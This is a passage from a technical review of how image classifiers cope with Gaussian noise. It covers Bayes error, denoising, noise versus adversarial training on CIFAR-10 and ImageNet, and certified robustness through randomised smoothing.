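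Ford and colleagues drew new noise each time they showed the network an image, so it can't have memorised the noise, but it can memorise the images underneath. Suppose a noisy picture comes from one of two known images a distance D apart. The best guess is the nearer one, and it is wrong with probability Φ(−D/(2σ)). Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are typically almost 20 apart. Even if they were only 5 apart, the guess at σ = 0.25 would be wrong less than once in 10²² tries. A network that has memorised the training set can therefore label its images correctly under heavy noise, even if that noise makes it impossible to tell whether an unfamiliar picture shows a cat or a dog.

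The network's 99.4% training accuracy shows that it is large enough and trained well enough to fit noisy images, so those limits don't explain its 62.2% test accuracy. The test errors may still be unavoidable, because a network can reach high training accuracy even when noise has destroyed a lot of information about the classes.

The gap between training and test accuracy is smaller on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs. An Inception v3 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise at σ = 0.4 reached 78.3% on noisy training images and 65.2% on noisy test images, a gap of 13 points, compared with 37 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. A larger training set would explain the smaller gap, but ImageNet photographs also have many more pixels, which makes their objects easier to see through noise of the same σ.

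The errors on CIFAR-10 are spread across many images. For a network trained and tested with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand.

### Lost information and too few examples

Networks lose accuracy under noise for three reasons. The noise may have destroyed the information that separates the classes, in which case no classifier could do better. The training set may be too small for the network to learn to use the information that remains. Or the network may have trained on noise that differs in kind or strength from the test noise.

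Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, study a simple model in which the cost of lost information and the cost of too few examples can be calculated separately. Each of two classes is a fixed pattern of n values plus Gaussian noise. The classifier doesn't know the patterns, so it averages N noisy training examples from each class and assigns a new input to the nearer average. Let r be half the distance between the two patterns, divided by σ. For large n, the error rate is approximately

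$$\Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+\frac1N\left(1+\frac{n}{2r^2}\right)+\frac{n}{4r^2N^2}}}\right).$$

With unlimited examples the averages match the true patterns, and the error rate falls to Φ(−r), the Bayes error, which is the lowest any classifier can achieve. For r = 1.5 it is 6.7%. With n = 2,000 and 100 examples per class, the error rate is 26%, so about three-quarters of the mistakes come from the shortage of examples. With 5,000 examples per class, the error rate is 7.5%.

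The number of values n matters because every value in each average still contains some noise. A classifier built to ignore the values that carry no information about the class would avoid their noise, but this one has to learn everything from the examples.

### Denoising before classifying

In theory, cleaning up noisy images before classifying them can't help an optimal classifier. Turgeman and Tirer prove, for two classes, that no processing of the input can lower the Bayes error. This is because the best classifier for the original input could do any useful processing itself.

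A classifier with limited training data, however, can benefit from having fewer input dimensions. In the model above, Turgeman and Tirer project the input onto fewer dimensions while keeping the distance between the two patterns unchanged. This reduces n in the error formula, which lowers the error rate for every finite N. Going from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 cuts the error rate from 26% to 20% with 100 examples per class, but only from 7.5% to 7.1% with 5,000.

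Turgeman and Tirer then tested denoising on CIFAR-10, with noise of the same strength in the training and test images. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a smaller network that reached 90% accuracy on clean images. A separate network, DnCNN, learned to remove noise from 15,000 images that were not in the classifier's training set. They trained one set of classifiers on noisy images and another on denoised ones, six times for each setting. The table gives average error rates on the test images.

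| Labelled training images | σ = 0.25, noisy | σ = 0.25, denoised | σ = 0.4, noisy | σ = 0.4, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 63.3% | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| 3,000 | 63.2% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 58.3% |
| 5,000 | 60.4% | 49.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| 10,000 | 46.2% | 42.4% | 54.7% | 49.6% |
| 25,000 | 38.5% | 36.0% | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| 35,000 | 35.8% | 33.8% | 45.4% | 43.2% |

Denoising improved accuracy in every case. At σ = 0.25, it removed 18% of the errors with 5,000 training images but only 5% with 35,000. This fits the theory, in which the benefit shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Replacing the denoiser with an encoder, which turns each image into a shorter list of learned features, gave larger gains.

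Some of the benefit may come from extra data rather than from denoising, because the denoiser had learned from 15,000 images that the classifier never saw. Turgeman and Tirer repeated the experiment with a denoiser trained only on noisy images and got similar results. That shows the denoiser doesn't need clean images, but it doesn't remove the advantage of the extra data. A fairer test would let the plain classifier learn from the same unlabelled images.

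The columns without denoising also show that larger training sets reduce errors. Between 10,000 and 35,000 images, each doubling cut the error rate by about 13% at σ = 0.25 and about 10% at σ = 0.4, and the error rate was still falling at 35,000. At least some of the errors at these noise levels therefore come from too little training data.

The ResNet-18 reached 64.2% accuracy at σ = 0.25 without denoising and 66.2% with it, compared with 62.2% for Ford and colleagues' much larger network. (Turgeman and Tirer don't state the pixel scale for CIFAR-10, but they give other noise levels as fractions of 255, which implies a scale from 0 to 1.) Other training methods can therefore beat Ford and colleagues' figures.

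### How much of the error is unavoidable?

To find out how accurate a network could be with unlimited data, one would need the Bayes error of the noisy images. It equals

$$1-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_y\, p(y\mid x)\Big],$$

where p(y | x) is the true probability that a noisy image x belongs to class y. The best classifier always picks the most probable class and is wrong whenever the image belongs to another one.

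More noise can never lower the Bayes error. For example, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 is equivalent to noise at σ = 0.15 with independent noise at σ = 0.2 added on top, because 0.15² + 0.2² = 0.25². Adding the extra noise is a form of processing, and no processing of the input can make an optimal classifier more accurate. We can't tell from this how much the Bayes error rises, if at all.

Any classifier's true error rate is an upper limit on the Bayes error. Ford and colleagues' results imply that the Bayes error is at most about 10% at σ = 0.075 and 23% at σ = 0.15, and Turgeman and Tirer's imply that it is at most about 34% at σ = 0.25 and 43% at σ = 0.4. A useful lower limit is much harder to find, because it has to hold for every possible classifier.

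Estimating p(y | x) directly from examples is impractical for images. Many methods compare class distributions by counting examples in small neighbourhoods, and the number of examples they need grows exponentially with the number of pixels. In *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by calculating the exact Bayes error of an approximate distribution. They train a normalising flow, a network that maps images to points in another space and can be reversed exactly. In that space, each class follows a Gaussian distribution with its own centre and the same spread as the other classes.

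A reversible transformation leaves the Bayes error unchanged, because any classifier for the transformed points can classify the images by transforming them first, and it makes the same mistakes. Theisen and colleagues can therefore calculate this error from the Gaussians. When all the Gaussians have the same spread, the boundaries between them are flat, and for ten classes the calculation reduces to integrals over nine dimensions, which a computer can evaluate accurately.

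The weak point is the flow, because if it describes the images badly, the calculation gives the exact answer for the wrong distribution. For clean MNIST, the method gives a plausible Bayes error of 0.01%. For clean CIFAR-10, it gives 2.46%, which must be far too high, since Theisen and colleagues list a network with an error rate of only 0.3%. For six of the eleven datasets they examined, the estimate was higher than an error rate that some network had already achieved. They suspect that CIFAR-10 has too few images to train an accurate flow.

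The same method is more convincing on artificial data. Theisen and colleagues widened the Gaussians and turned the resulting points back into images, making versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a known Bayes error. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images came close to the best possible error rate on the easy versions and fell further behind on the harder ones. If pixel noise has a similar effect, the avoidable share of a network's errors may grow with σ too. But widening the Gaussians changes the shapes in the pictures and isn't equivalent to adding noise to the pixels.

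Another approach estimates p(y | x) from people's labels. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports that annotators disagreed on more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. Each class's share of the votes can serve as an estimate of its probability. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows that raw estimates of this kind are too uncertain, which makes the Bayes error look much too large. Adjusting the probabilities to fit the observed labels gives far more reasonable values. These results are for clean images. Applying the method to noise would require many people to label noisy images, and their vote shares would match the true probabilities only if they used all the information left in each image.

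*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) applies the idea to classifiers that have to be right for most, but not all, small changes to an image. Its experiments include CIFAR-10 and two synthetic datasets in which each input is just two numbers. The distribution of each class has an exact formula in one of the synthetic datasets, Moons, but not in CIFAR-10.

No one has yet credibly estimated the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 under Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.25 it could be anywhere between nearly zero and about 34%. The steady gains from more training data make the top of that range unlikely, but they don't show where the error would level off.

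### When training and test noise differ

Researchers can more easily measure how much accuracy a network loses when training and test noise differ, because they can keep the test images fixed and change only the training. The table shows how Ford and colleagues' three Wide ResNets performed on CIFAR-10-C in 2019.

| Training | Shot noise | Speckle noise | Impulse noise | Contrast | All corruptions reported |
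|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 59.3% | 62.8% | 53.3% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| Gaussian noise up to σ = 0.1 | 91.8% | 91.1% | 81.5% | 58.9% | 81.2% |
| Gaussian noise up to σ = 0.4 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 41.5% | 74.7% |

Training on Gaussian noise with a limit of 0.1 reduced the error rate on shot noise from 40.7% to 8.2%, so the training noise only had to be similar to the test noise to produce this improvement. Both networks were tested on the same images, so about four-fifths of the standard network's errors came from its training rather than from lost information.

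Too much training noise was also harmful. Raising the limit to 0.4 improved accuracy only on impulse noise, which changes individual pixels the most. Both noise-trained networks did much worse than the standard one on low-contrast images. At the highest severity, the standard network got 85.7% of images right, compared with 19.4% and 18.0% for the noise-trained networks. A likely reason is that noise training teaches a network to ignore faint variations, including those that distinguish the object in a low-contrast image.

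Even a barely visible mismatch between training and test images can greatly reduce accuracy. One of Ford and colleagues' ImageNet networks, trained on Gaussian noise, classified 57% of uncompressed images correctly at the highest severity of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the benchmark. Its accuracy was 10% on the published files, which store the same noisy images as compressed JPEGs. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its files are uncompressed.

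In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They varied the share of images with added Gaussian noise in nine steps from 0% to 100%, at σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and repeated each experiment ten times. When every test image was noisy, adding noise to just 5% of the training images produced a large gain in accuracy, and shares above about 10% added little. Accuracy on clean images stayed fairly stable at σ = 0.1 whatever the share, but fell at σ = 0.3 and 0.5 as the share increased.

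The pattern was similar for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. With a fifth of the pixels affected, a network trained on clean images got about 25% of the test images right. Adding the noise to between 10% and 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, close to the network's 93% accuracy on clean images. So the noise destroyed very little of the information needed for classification.

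Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues' σ values aren't safe to compare with the others. They don't state a pixel scale, and they normalise the images, which usually means subtracting the mean pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. If they added the noise after that step, their σ = 0.5 would be only about 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, varied the training and test noise independently on MNIST. They replaced each pixel, with probability p, by a random value between 0 and 1, and trained small fully connected networks at 21 values of p. Accuracy at a given level of test noise was highest when the training noise was about equal to it. Training at p = 0.65 gave the best average accuracy over all test levels, which is useful when the amount of test noise isn't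 known in advance. But each network, whatever its training noise, was most accurate on clean test images.

### Very heavy training noise

Tahmassebpur and colleagues mainly studied training images that a person could hardly recognise. Networks trained on images with three-quarters of the pixels replaced still classified 80% to 90% of clean test images correctly on MNIST, and 70% to 80% on Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Accuracy dropped to the level of guessing only when almost every pixel was random.

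The explanation turns out to be simple. Under very heavy noise, a wide network stops learning detailed features and compares each new image with the average training image of each class. If m_i is the average clean image of class i and m is the average of all the training images, the network chooses the class with the highest score

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k\,(m_{i,k}-m_k).$$

Tahmassebpur and colleagues derive this rule for infinitely wide, fully connected networks of any depth. If the training images were pure noise, they would be interchangeable, and the network would treat them all alike. A weak trace of the real images breaks this symmetry. To a first approximation, the network responds in the same way to each example in a class, so only the class average affects its answer. Averaging partly cancels the random noise but preserves the class pattern. Turgeman and Tirer chose the same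 kind of classifier for their model.

The theory also predicts how the strength of the class signal compares with the leftover noise in the network's output. Their squared ratio grows in proportion to

$$(1-p)^2\,\frac{nN}{C},$$

where N is now the total number of training images and C is the number of classes. Halving the share of pixels that survive therefore requires four times as many training images to compensate. On MNIST with 97% of the pixels replaced, Tahmassebpur and colleagues changed the number of images and resized them to change n. On a logarithmic plot of the measured ratio against nN, the slope was 1.03, very close to the predicted value of 1.

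With 4,000 training images, networks began to depart from the simple rule when p fell below about 0.9. In a version with additive Gaussian noise, pixel values were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and each training image was then (1 − p) parts image and p parts noise. At p = 0.9 the noise is nine times as strong as the image. On MNIST that is a σ of almost 3 on the scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the level at which Ford and colleagues' standard network still got 96.9% right. The collapse to class averages is therefore an extreme case, and it doesn't explain the errors on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.15 or 0.25.

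It also doesn't guarantee good accuracy on other data. The rule works on MNIST because digits are centred and similar in size, so the average 3 looks different from the average 7. The experiments didn't include CIFAR-10, but its objects vary in position, colour and background, so their class averages are probably a much poorer guide.

### People and networks

In early comparisons, people did better than deep networks. Ford and colleagues described networks as "distinctly subhuman" on images with Gaussian noise, citing a 2017 study by Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues also found that people did much better than networks on distorted images.

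That has since changed, at least for large photographs. *LAION-C* (2025) compared people with a range of vision models on images with several artificial distortions, and the best models matched or slightly outperformed people overall. These models usually did better when the distortion hid parts of the image or altered its brightness. People remained competitive at the highest intensities and beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion made of vertical lines. Older networks, including the ResNet family used in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments above, were far behind people on the more complex distortions.

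None of these distortions was Gaussian noise, so the comparison doesn't directly update the 2017 result. It also doesn't include human accuracy on CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, which would help show whether a network that gets about two-thirds of them right is missing something people can see.

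## Does robustness to Gaussian noise bring robustness to attack, or the reverse?

Ford and colleagues argue that errors under noise and errors under attack come from the same error set, so reducing one kind should reduce the other. If a network misclassifies even a small share of noisy images, we should expect adversarial examples, and we don't need a strange decision boundary to explain them. Their evidence consists of measurements on trained networks, a theorem about Gaussian noise and a comparison of training methods. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training clearly improves accuracy under noise, but noise training helps much less against attacks.

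### Noise tolerance and attack distance

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. If the boundary were flat, that error would be at a distance d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is 2.33σ for an error rate μ of 1%.

The comparison covered three CIFAR-10 networks: a standard one, one trained on noise up to σ = 0.4, and the adversarially trained one that Mądry and colleagues had released. In all three, the distance from most images to the nearest error was close to what a flat boundary would predict from the tolerated noise level. Both kinds of training increased the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error, on average. Noise training had more effect on the noise level, and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially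 trained network deviated most from the prediction, with errors farther away than a flat boundary would put them.

The search stopped at a distance of 1, so it can't test the prediction for images that tolerate noise above about σ = 0.43. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the recorded distances are upper bounds.

One image shows the link between the two kinds of error clearly. The network misclassified about 1.7% of its noisy copies at σ = 0.05, which would put a flat boundary 0.11 from the clean image. PGD found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the misclassified copies. Each was about 2.8 from the clean image, but their average was only 0.33 away and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancelled most of the noise and left the part that pointed towards the boundary, so random errors alone were enough to build a small adversarial change.

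Other two-dimensional slices through image space were more complicated. In one, the boundary passed close to two random errors but far from the clean image. In another, the PGD error and the random error belonged to different classes.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The measurements depend on how flat the boundaries of trained networks are, but the theorem that Ford and colleagues use applies to any error set, however irregular.

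Take an image, add Gaussian noise at level σ, and let μ be the probability that the noisy copy lands in the error set E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality says that, for any distance r,

$$\Pr\big[\text{a noisy copy lies within } r \text{ of } E\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality takes its name from the old problem of finding the shape with the shortest perimeter for a given area, which is a circle. Of all shapes with that area, a circle also gains the least area when its edge moves outwards by a fixed distance, because the gain is roughly the perimeter times that distance. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that a noisy copy lands in the set. The shape that gains the least probability is then a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

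The flat-boundary formula puts the boundary of a half-space with probability μ at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the clean image. Adding every point within r of the half-space moves this boundary r closer to the image and raises the probability to the right-hand side of the inequality. Any other error set with the same μ gains at least as much probability when it is expanded by r.

Setting the right-hand side to one half gives r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So if μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within r of an error. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy CIFAR-10 images are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 95% are within 0.4. To keep half of the copies more than 0.5 from any error, the network would need an error rate below about one in 3.5 million.

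To see how close real networks come to this limit, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy and took the median distance to an error. For the five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks they tested, the distances were close to the largest that the inequality allows. If the errors PGD found were about as close as the nearest ones, changing the shape of the error set would barely increase these distances, and the only way to increase them much would be to reduce the error rate under noise.

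### From noisy images to clean ones

Attackers usually start from a clean image, and the inequality doesn't limit how far that image is from an error. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies fall beyond that distance and are misclassified. Half of the noisy copies are within 0.16 of an error, as the inequality requires. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance that a flat boundary with the same error rate would give.

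A network can also be robust to Gaussian noise but vulnerable to attack. A tiny region of errors right beside the clean image would add almost nothing to the error rate under noise, but an attacker could still use it.

An error rate under noise therefore doesn't prove that a clean image has a nearby adversarial example unless the boundary is also nearly flat. The first set of measurements supports a nearly flat boundary for the CIFAR-10 networks, but Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception. The "natural consequence" in the paper's title is a mathematical fact for noisy images, but for clean images it is a regularity observed in trained networks.

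### Training on one and testing on the other

If the two problems are closely related, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C in 2019. The table gives average accuracy over the five severities, except where labeled as the most severe level.

| Corruption | Standard network | Adversarial training | Noise training, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
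| All corruptions reported | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Adversarial training more than halved the error rate on shot noise, even though the network had trained on attacks rather than random noise. This is good evidence that robustness to attack can bring robustness to noise. However, both treatments made the network much worse on fog and low contrast.

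The small overall gain also depends on how the results are averaged. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, calculated a second score by dividing a network's error rate on each corruption by the standard network's and averaging the ratios. Noise training scored 98% and adversarial training 108%, where 100% means no change. By this measure adversarial training did slightly more harm than good, because a few extra errors raise the ratio sharply on corruptions where the standard network makes few errors.

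Ford and colleagues report that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to small attacks, though less than adversarial training did. They also tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only hid the gradients that an attack relies on, without making networks more robust. None of the defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues therefore propose the error rate under noise as a quick check on new defences. A defence that fails deserves suspicion, but passing is weak evidence of robustness, since a network can pass by training on noise.

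### Fog, contrast and spatial frequency

Yin and colleagues use spatial frequency to explain why the same training helps with noise and hurts with fog. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up edges and fine texture. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does. Blur also affects mainly the high frequencies, by removing them, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low ones.

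On this account, noise training and adversarial training both lead a network to ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones. This helps against high-frequency corruption but hurts against low-frequency corruption.

Yin and colleagues tested the idea by adding one wave at a time, with an ℓ2 length of 4, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks did far better at high frequencies but slightly worse at the very lowest. When the noise was stronger, with a length of 8, and confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of either of the others.

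They also put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network. Without any noise training, the filter raised average accuracy on shot noise from 67.7% to 74.5% and lowered it on fog from 90.0% to 81.9%. Noise training produces the same pattern, so the evidence for the frequency explanation is more than a correlation.

Ignoring high frequencies lowers accuracy on clean images as well. Clean accuracy in these experiments was 96.3% for the standard network, 93.7% after noise training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes a considerable loss of clean accuracy when training removes a network's high-frequency features.

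The explanation works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that had the same strength as fog at each frequency. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on actual fog fell at every severity, including from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. They suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because the low ones contain most of the image content.

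The trade-off can be avoided. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations tuned for clean accuracy, averaged 86.1% on CIFAR-10-C even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes. It improved accuracy on fog and contrast as well as noise, although its 78.3% accuracy on shot noise was well below that of noise training.

Frequency also helps explain why noise training is a weak defence. PGD changes that fool a standard network are spread evenly across frequencies, while those that fool an adversarially trained network are concentrated in low frequencies, because PGD exploits whichever frequencies the network is still sensitive to. An attacker can presumably do the same to a noise-trained network, and this is also why compressing an image or filtering out its fine detail doesn't stop attacks.

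### The case against noise training

Sutton and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion about noise training. They repeated their two-class CIFAR-10 experiments, adding random noise to every training image. The noise for each pixel value was uniform between −a and a, with a set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The attack was again the one-direction search, up to a length of 5. The table gives medians for clean test images over the nine pairs of consecutively numbered classes.

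| Training noise | Equivalent σ | Clean accuracy | Correct images that the attack flipped | Average length of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.83 |
| a = 0.1 | 0.06 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 0.59 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.29 | 88.8% | 98.0% | 0.77 |
| a = 1 | 0.58 | 84.0% | 97.1% | 1.05 |

Noise of about the same average length, drawn from a ball, gave similar results. Sutton and colleagues conclude that training with noise does little to reduce susceptibility to attack and lowers accuracy a lot.

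These results conflict less with those of Ford and colleagues than they appear to. The attack could change an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 5, ten times the usual budget of 0.5. A defence that increased the distance to every boundary from 0.2 to 1 would be a great success by ordinary standards, but the attack could still flip every image. The share of flipped images therefore can't show the moderate gains at small distances that Ford and colleagues describe.

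The large loss of accuracy comes from heavy noise. At a = 0.1, the setting closest to Ford and colleagues' milder noise training, the median clean accuracy fell by only one point. Ford and colleagues' noise levels also started from zero, so their networks trained on many nearly clean images. Sutton and colleagues trained on noise of a fixed strength.

The attack lengths are harder to reconcile with Ford and colleagues' finding that noise training moved errors farther away. With a = 0.1, the average successful attack became shorter for all nine pairs of classes. One possible reason is that the one-direction attack overestimates some distances. If noise training smooths the network, the gradient may point more directly toward the boundary, and the recorded length can fall even though the boundary hasn't moved closer. A stronger attack on the same networks would show whether the boundary moved.

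With a = 1, the average length rose for six of the nine pairs. Sutton and colleagues warn that this may not be a real improvement. The less accurate networks misclassify more clean images, probably including many that were close to the boundary, and the averages leave those images out.

Rare errors are also difficult to remove by sampling. Ford and colleagues went through the CIFAR-10 training set 200 times, so the network saw each image with about 200 different draws of noise. An error that occurs on fewer than one draw in 200 will often not appear during training. At σ = 0.1, that error rate corresponds to a flat decision boundary 0.26 from the image, about half the usual ℓ2 budget. At σ = 0.4 the distance would be about 1, but noise that strong also makes many images hard to classify. The calculation is rough, because the loss also rewards confident answers and what the network learns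 from one image carries over to others, but it suggests why PGD, which searches for the rare errors directly, is much more effective for training.

### Robustness to most changes

For some purposes, being right on nearly all small changes may be enough. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a standard between the average and the worst case. An image counts as probabilistically robust if

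$$\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]\ge 1-\rho,$$

where δ is a random change drawn uniformly from the attacker's budget and ρ is the share of failures that the user will tolerate. With ρ = 0.01, the network must be right on at least 99% of the allowed changes.

To train for this, they draw a set of random changes for each image and concentrate on the worst ones. The training loss is the average over the worst fraction ρ of changes, which one can write as

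$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big(\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\max\{L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\alpha,\,0\}\big]\Big).$$

At the minimum, α is the loss threshold that a fraction ρ of the random changes exceed, and only those changes affect the network's parameters. Finding α is an easy one-dimensional problem, so the method takes much less computation than adversarial training. The method resembles ordinary noise training when ρ is large and concentrates on the single worst draw when ρ is near zero.

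Robey and colleagues used ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. Noise training here means training on random changes drawn uniformly within the same budget.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on random changes | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Images right on at least 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, noise training | 94.2% | 91.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
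| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with PGD | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, probabilistic method | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| MNIST, standard | 99.4% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 96.7% |
| MNIST, noise training | 99.4% | 99.1% | 5.2% | 97.3% |
| MNIST, adversarial training with PGD | 99.2% | 99.1% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, probabilistic method | 99.3% | 99.3% | 26.0% | 98.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the probabilistic method kept almost all of the clean accuracy and beat every alternative on its own measure by more than five points. On MNIST, it led adversarial training by only 0.2 points, or 20 test images.

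The comparison with noise training on CIFAR-10 needs some caution because, surprisingly, training on the random changes made no difference to accuracy on them. The changes are equivalent to noise at about σ = 0.018, and Ford and colleagues' network reached 94.8% accuracy when they trained and tested it at σ = 0.025. A better noise-trained network might have closed much of the gap.

The robust accuracy figures show how little protection this standard offers against an attacker. The probabilistically trained CIFAR-10 network was right on at least 99% of random changes for 88.6% of images, yet PGD fooled it on more than 99% of them. A flat boundary explains how both can be true. At σ = 0.018, an error rate of 1% puts the boundary only 0.042 from the image. If the weights are evenly spread, an attacker can cross it by changing every pixel value by about a fifth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.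 (Image files can't store a change that small, but moving a fifth of the values by one whole step shifts the score by the same amount.)

The same geometry affects a theoretical result. For two classes with Gaussian distributions, Robey and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy from probabilistic robustness shrinks like 1/√n for any ρ above zero, where n is the number of input values, but that the loss from full robustness (ρ = 0) doesn't shrink. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the result as an advantage over adversarial training. But the loss shrinks because the requirement becomes easier to meet. As the √n ratio implies, a classifier can be right on 99% of changes of a given length with a boundary that lies closer to the image as n grows, so it gives up less accuracy and gets less protection.

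Probabilistic robustness can imply full robustness at a shorter distance if the classifier takes a vote. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* proves that the best classifier by the probabilistic standard gives each image the most common label in its neighbourhood. Suppose two images are both probabilistically robust but have different labels. The first image's label covers at least 1 − ρ of its own neighbourhood and at most ρ of the second image's. If the images were close together, their neighbourhoods would overlap too much for these shares to differ so widely. With Gaussian neighbourhoods of σ = 0.1 and ρ = 1%, the images must be at least 0.47 apart. Half of that is 0.23, which the flat-boundary formula also gives, but this argument doesn't require the boundary to be flat.

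## Can accuracy under Gaussian noise be turned into a guarantee against attack?

High accuracy on noisy images is weak evidence that a network can resist an attack, but noise can also be part of the defence. Suppose a system adds fresh Gaussian noise to every input before classifying it. An attacker then has to choose a change without knowing the noise, and a small change barely alters the distribution of noisy images that reach the network. Accuracy under noise therefore does imply a guarantee in the ℓ2 norm for the whole system, though not for the network alone.

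### Classifying one noisy copy

The simplest system adds noise once and returns the network's answer. An attack δ moves the centre of the noise distribution from x to x + δ. For any set of images, this changes the probability that the noisy input falls in the set by at most 2Φ(‖δ‖₂/2σ) − 1. The images that the network labels correctly form one such set. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, use this to show that, for any attack of ℓ2 length up to ε,

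$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\ge\;\text{noisy accuracy}-\Big[2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big].$$

A network with 66% noisy accuracy at σ = 0.25 therefore keeps an average accuracy of at least 28% against every attack of length up to 0.25. At a length of 0.5, the bracket equals 68 points, which is more than the network's 66%, so no accuracy is guaranteed. Pinot and colleagues report a guaranteed accuracy of 45% at a length of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with 82% clean accuracy. However, their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this length corresponds to 0.25 on the usual scale of 0 to 1.

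### Taking a vote

The guarantee improves a lot if the system classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. This is randomised smoothing. Write f for the original network, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big].$$

Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of every other class. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the vote can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

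$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, so the radius is 0.58. A typical draw of this noise on CIFAR-10 has length 13.86, about 24 times the radius.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, whatever its architecture or decision boundary. Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for the same vote, but with smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is the largest possible if nothing is known about the base classifier except p_A and p_B.

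### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier correctly labels a share p_A of the noisy copies. An attack δ shifts the distribution of these copies by δ. In the worst case, the classifier is correct only on the set of images that has probability p_A under the original distribution and the smallest possible probability under the shifted one.

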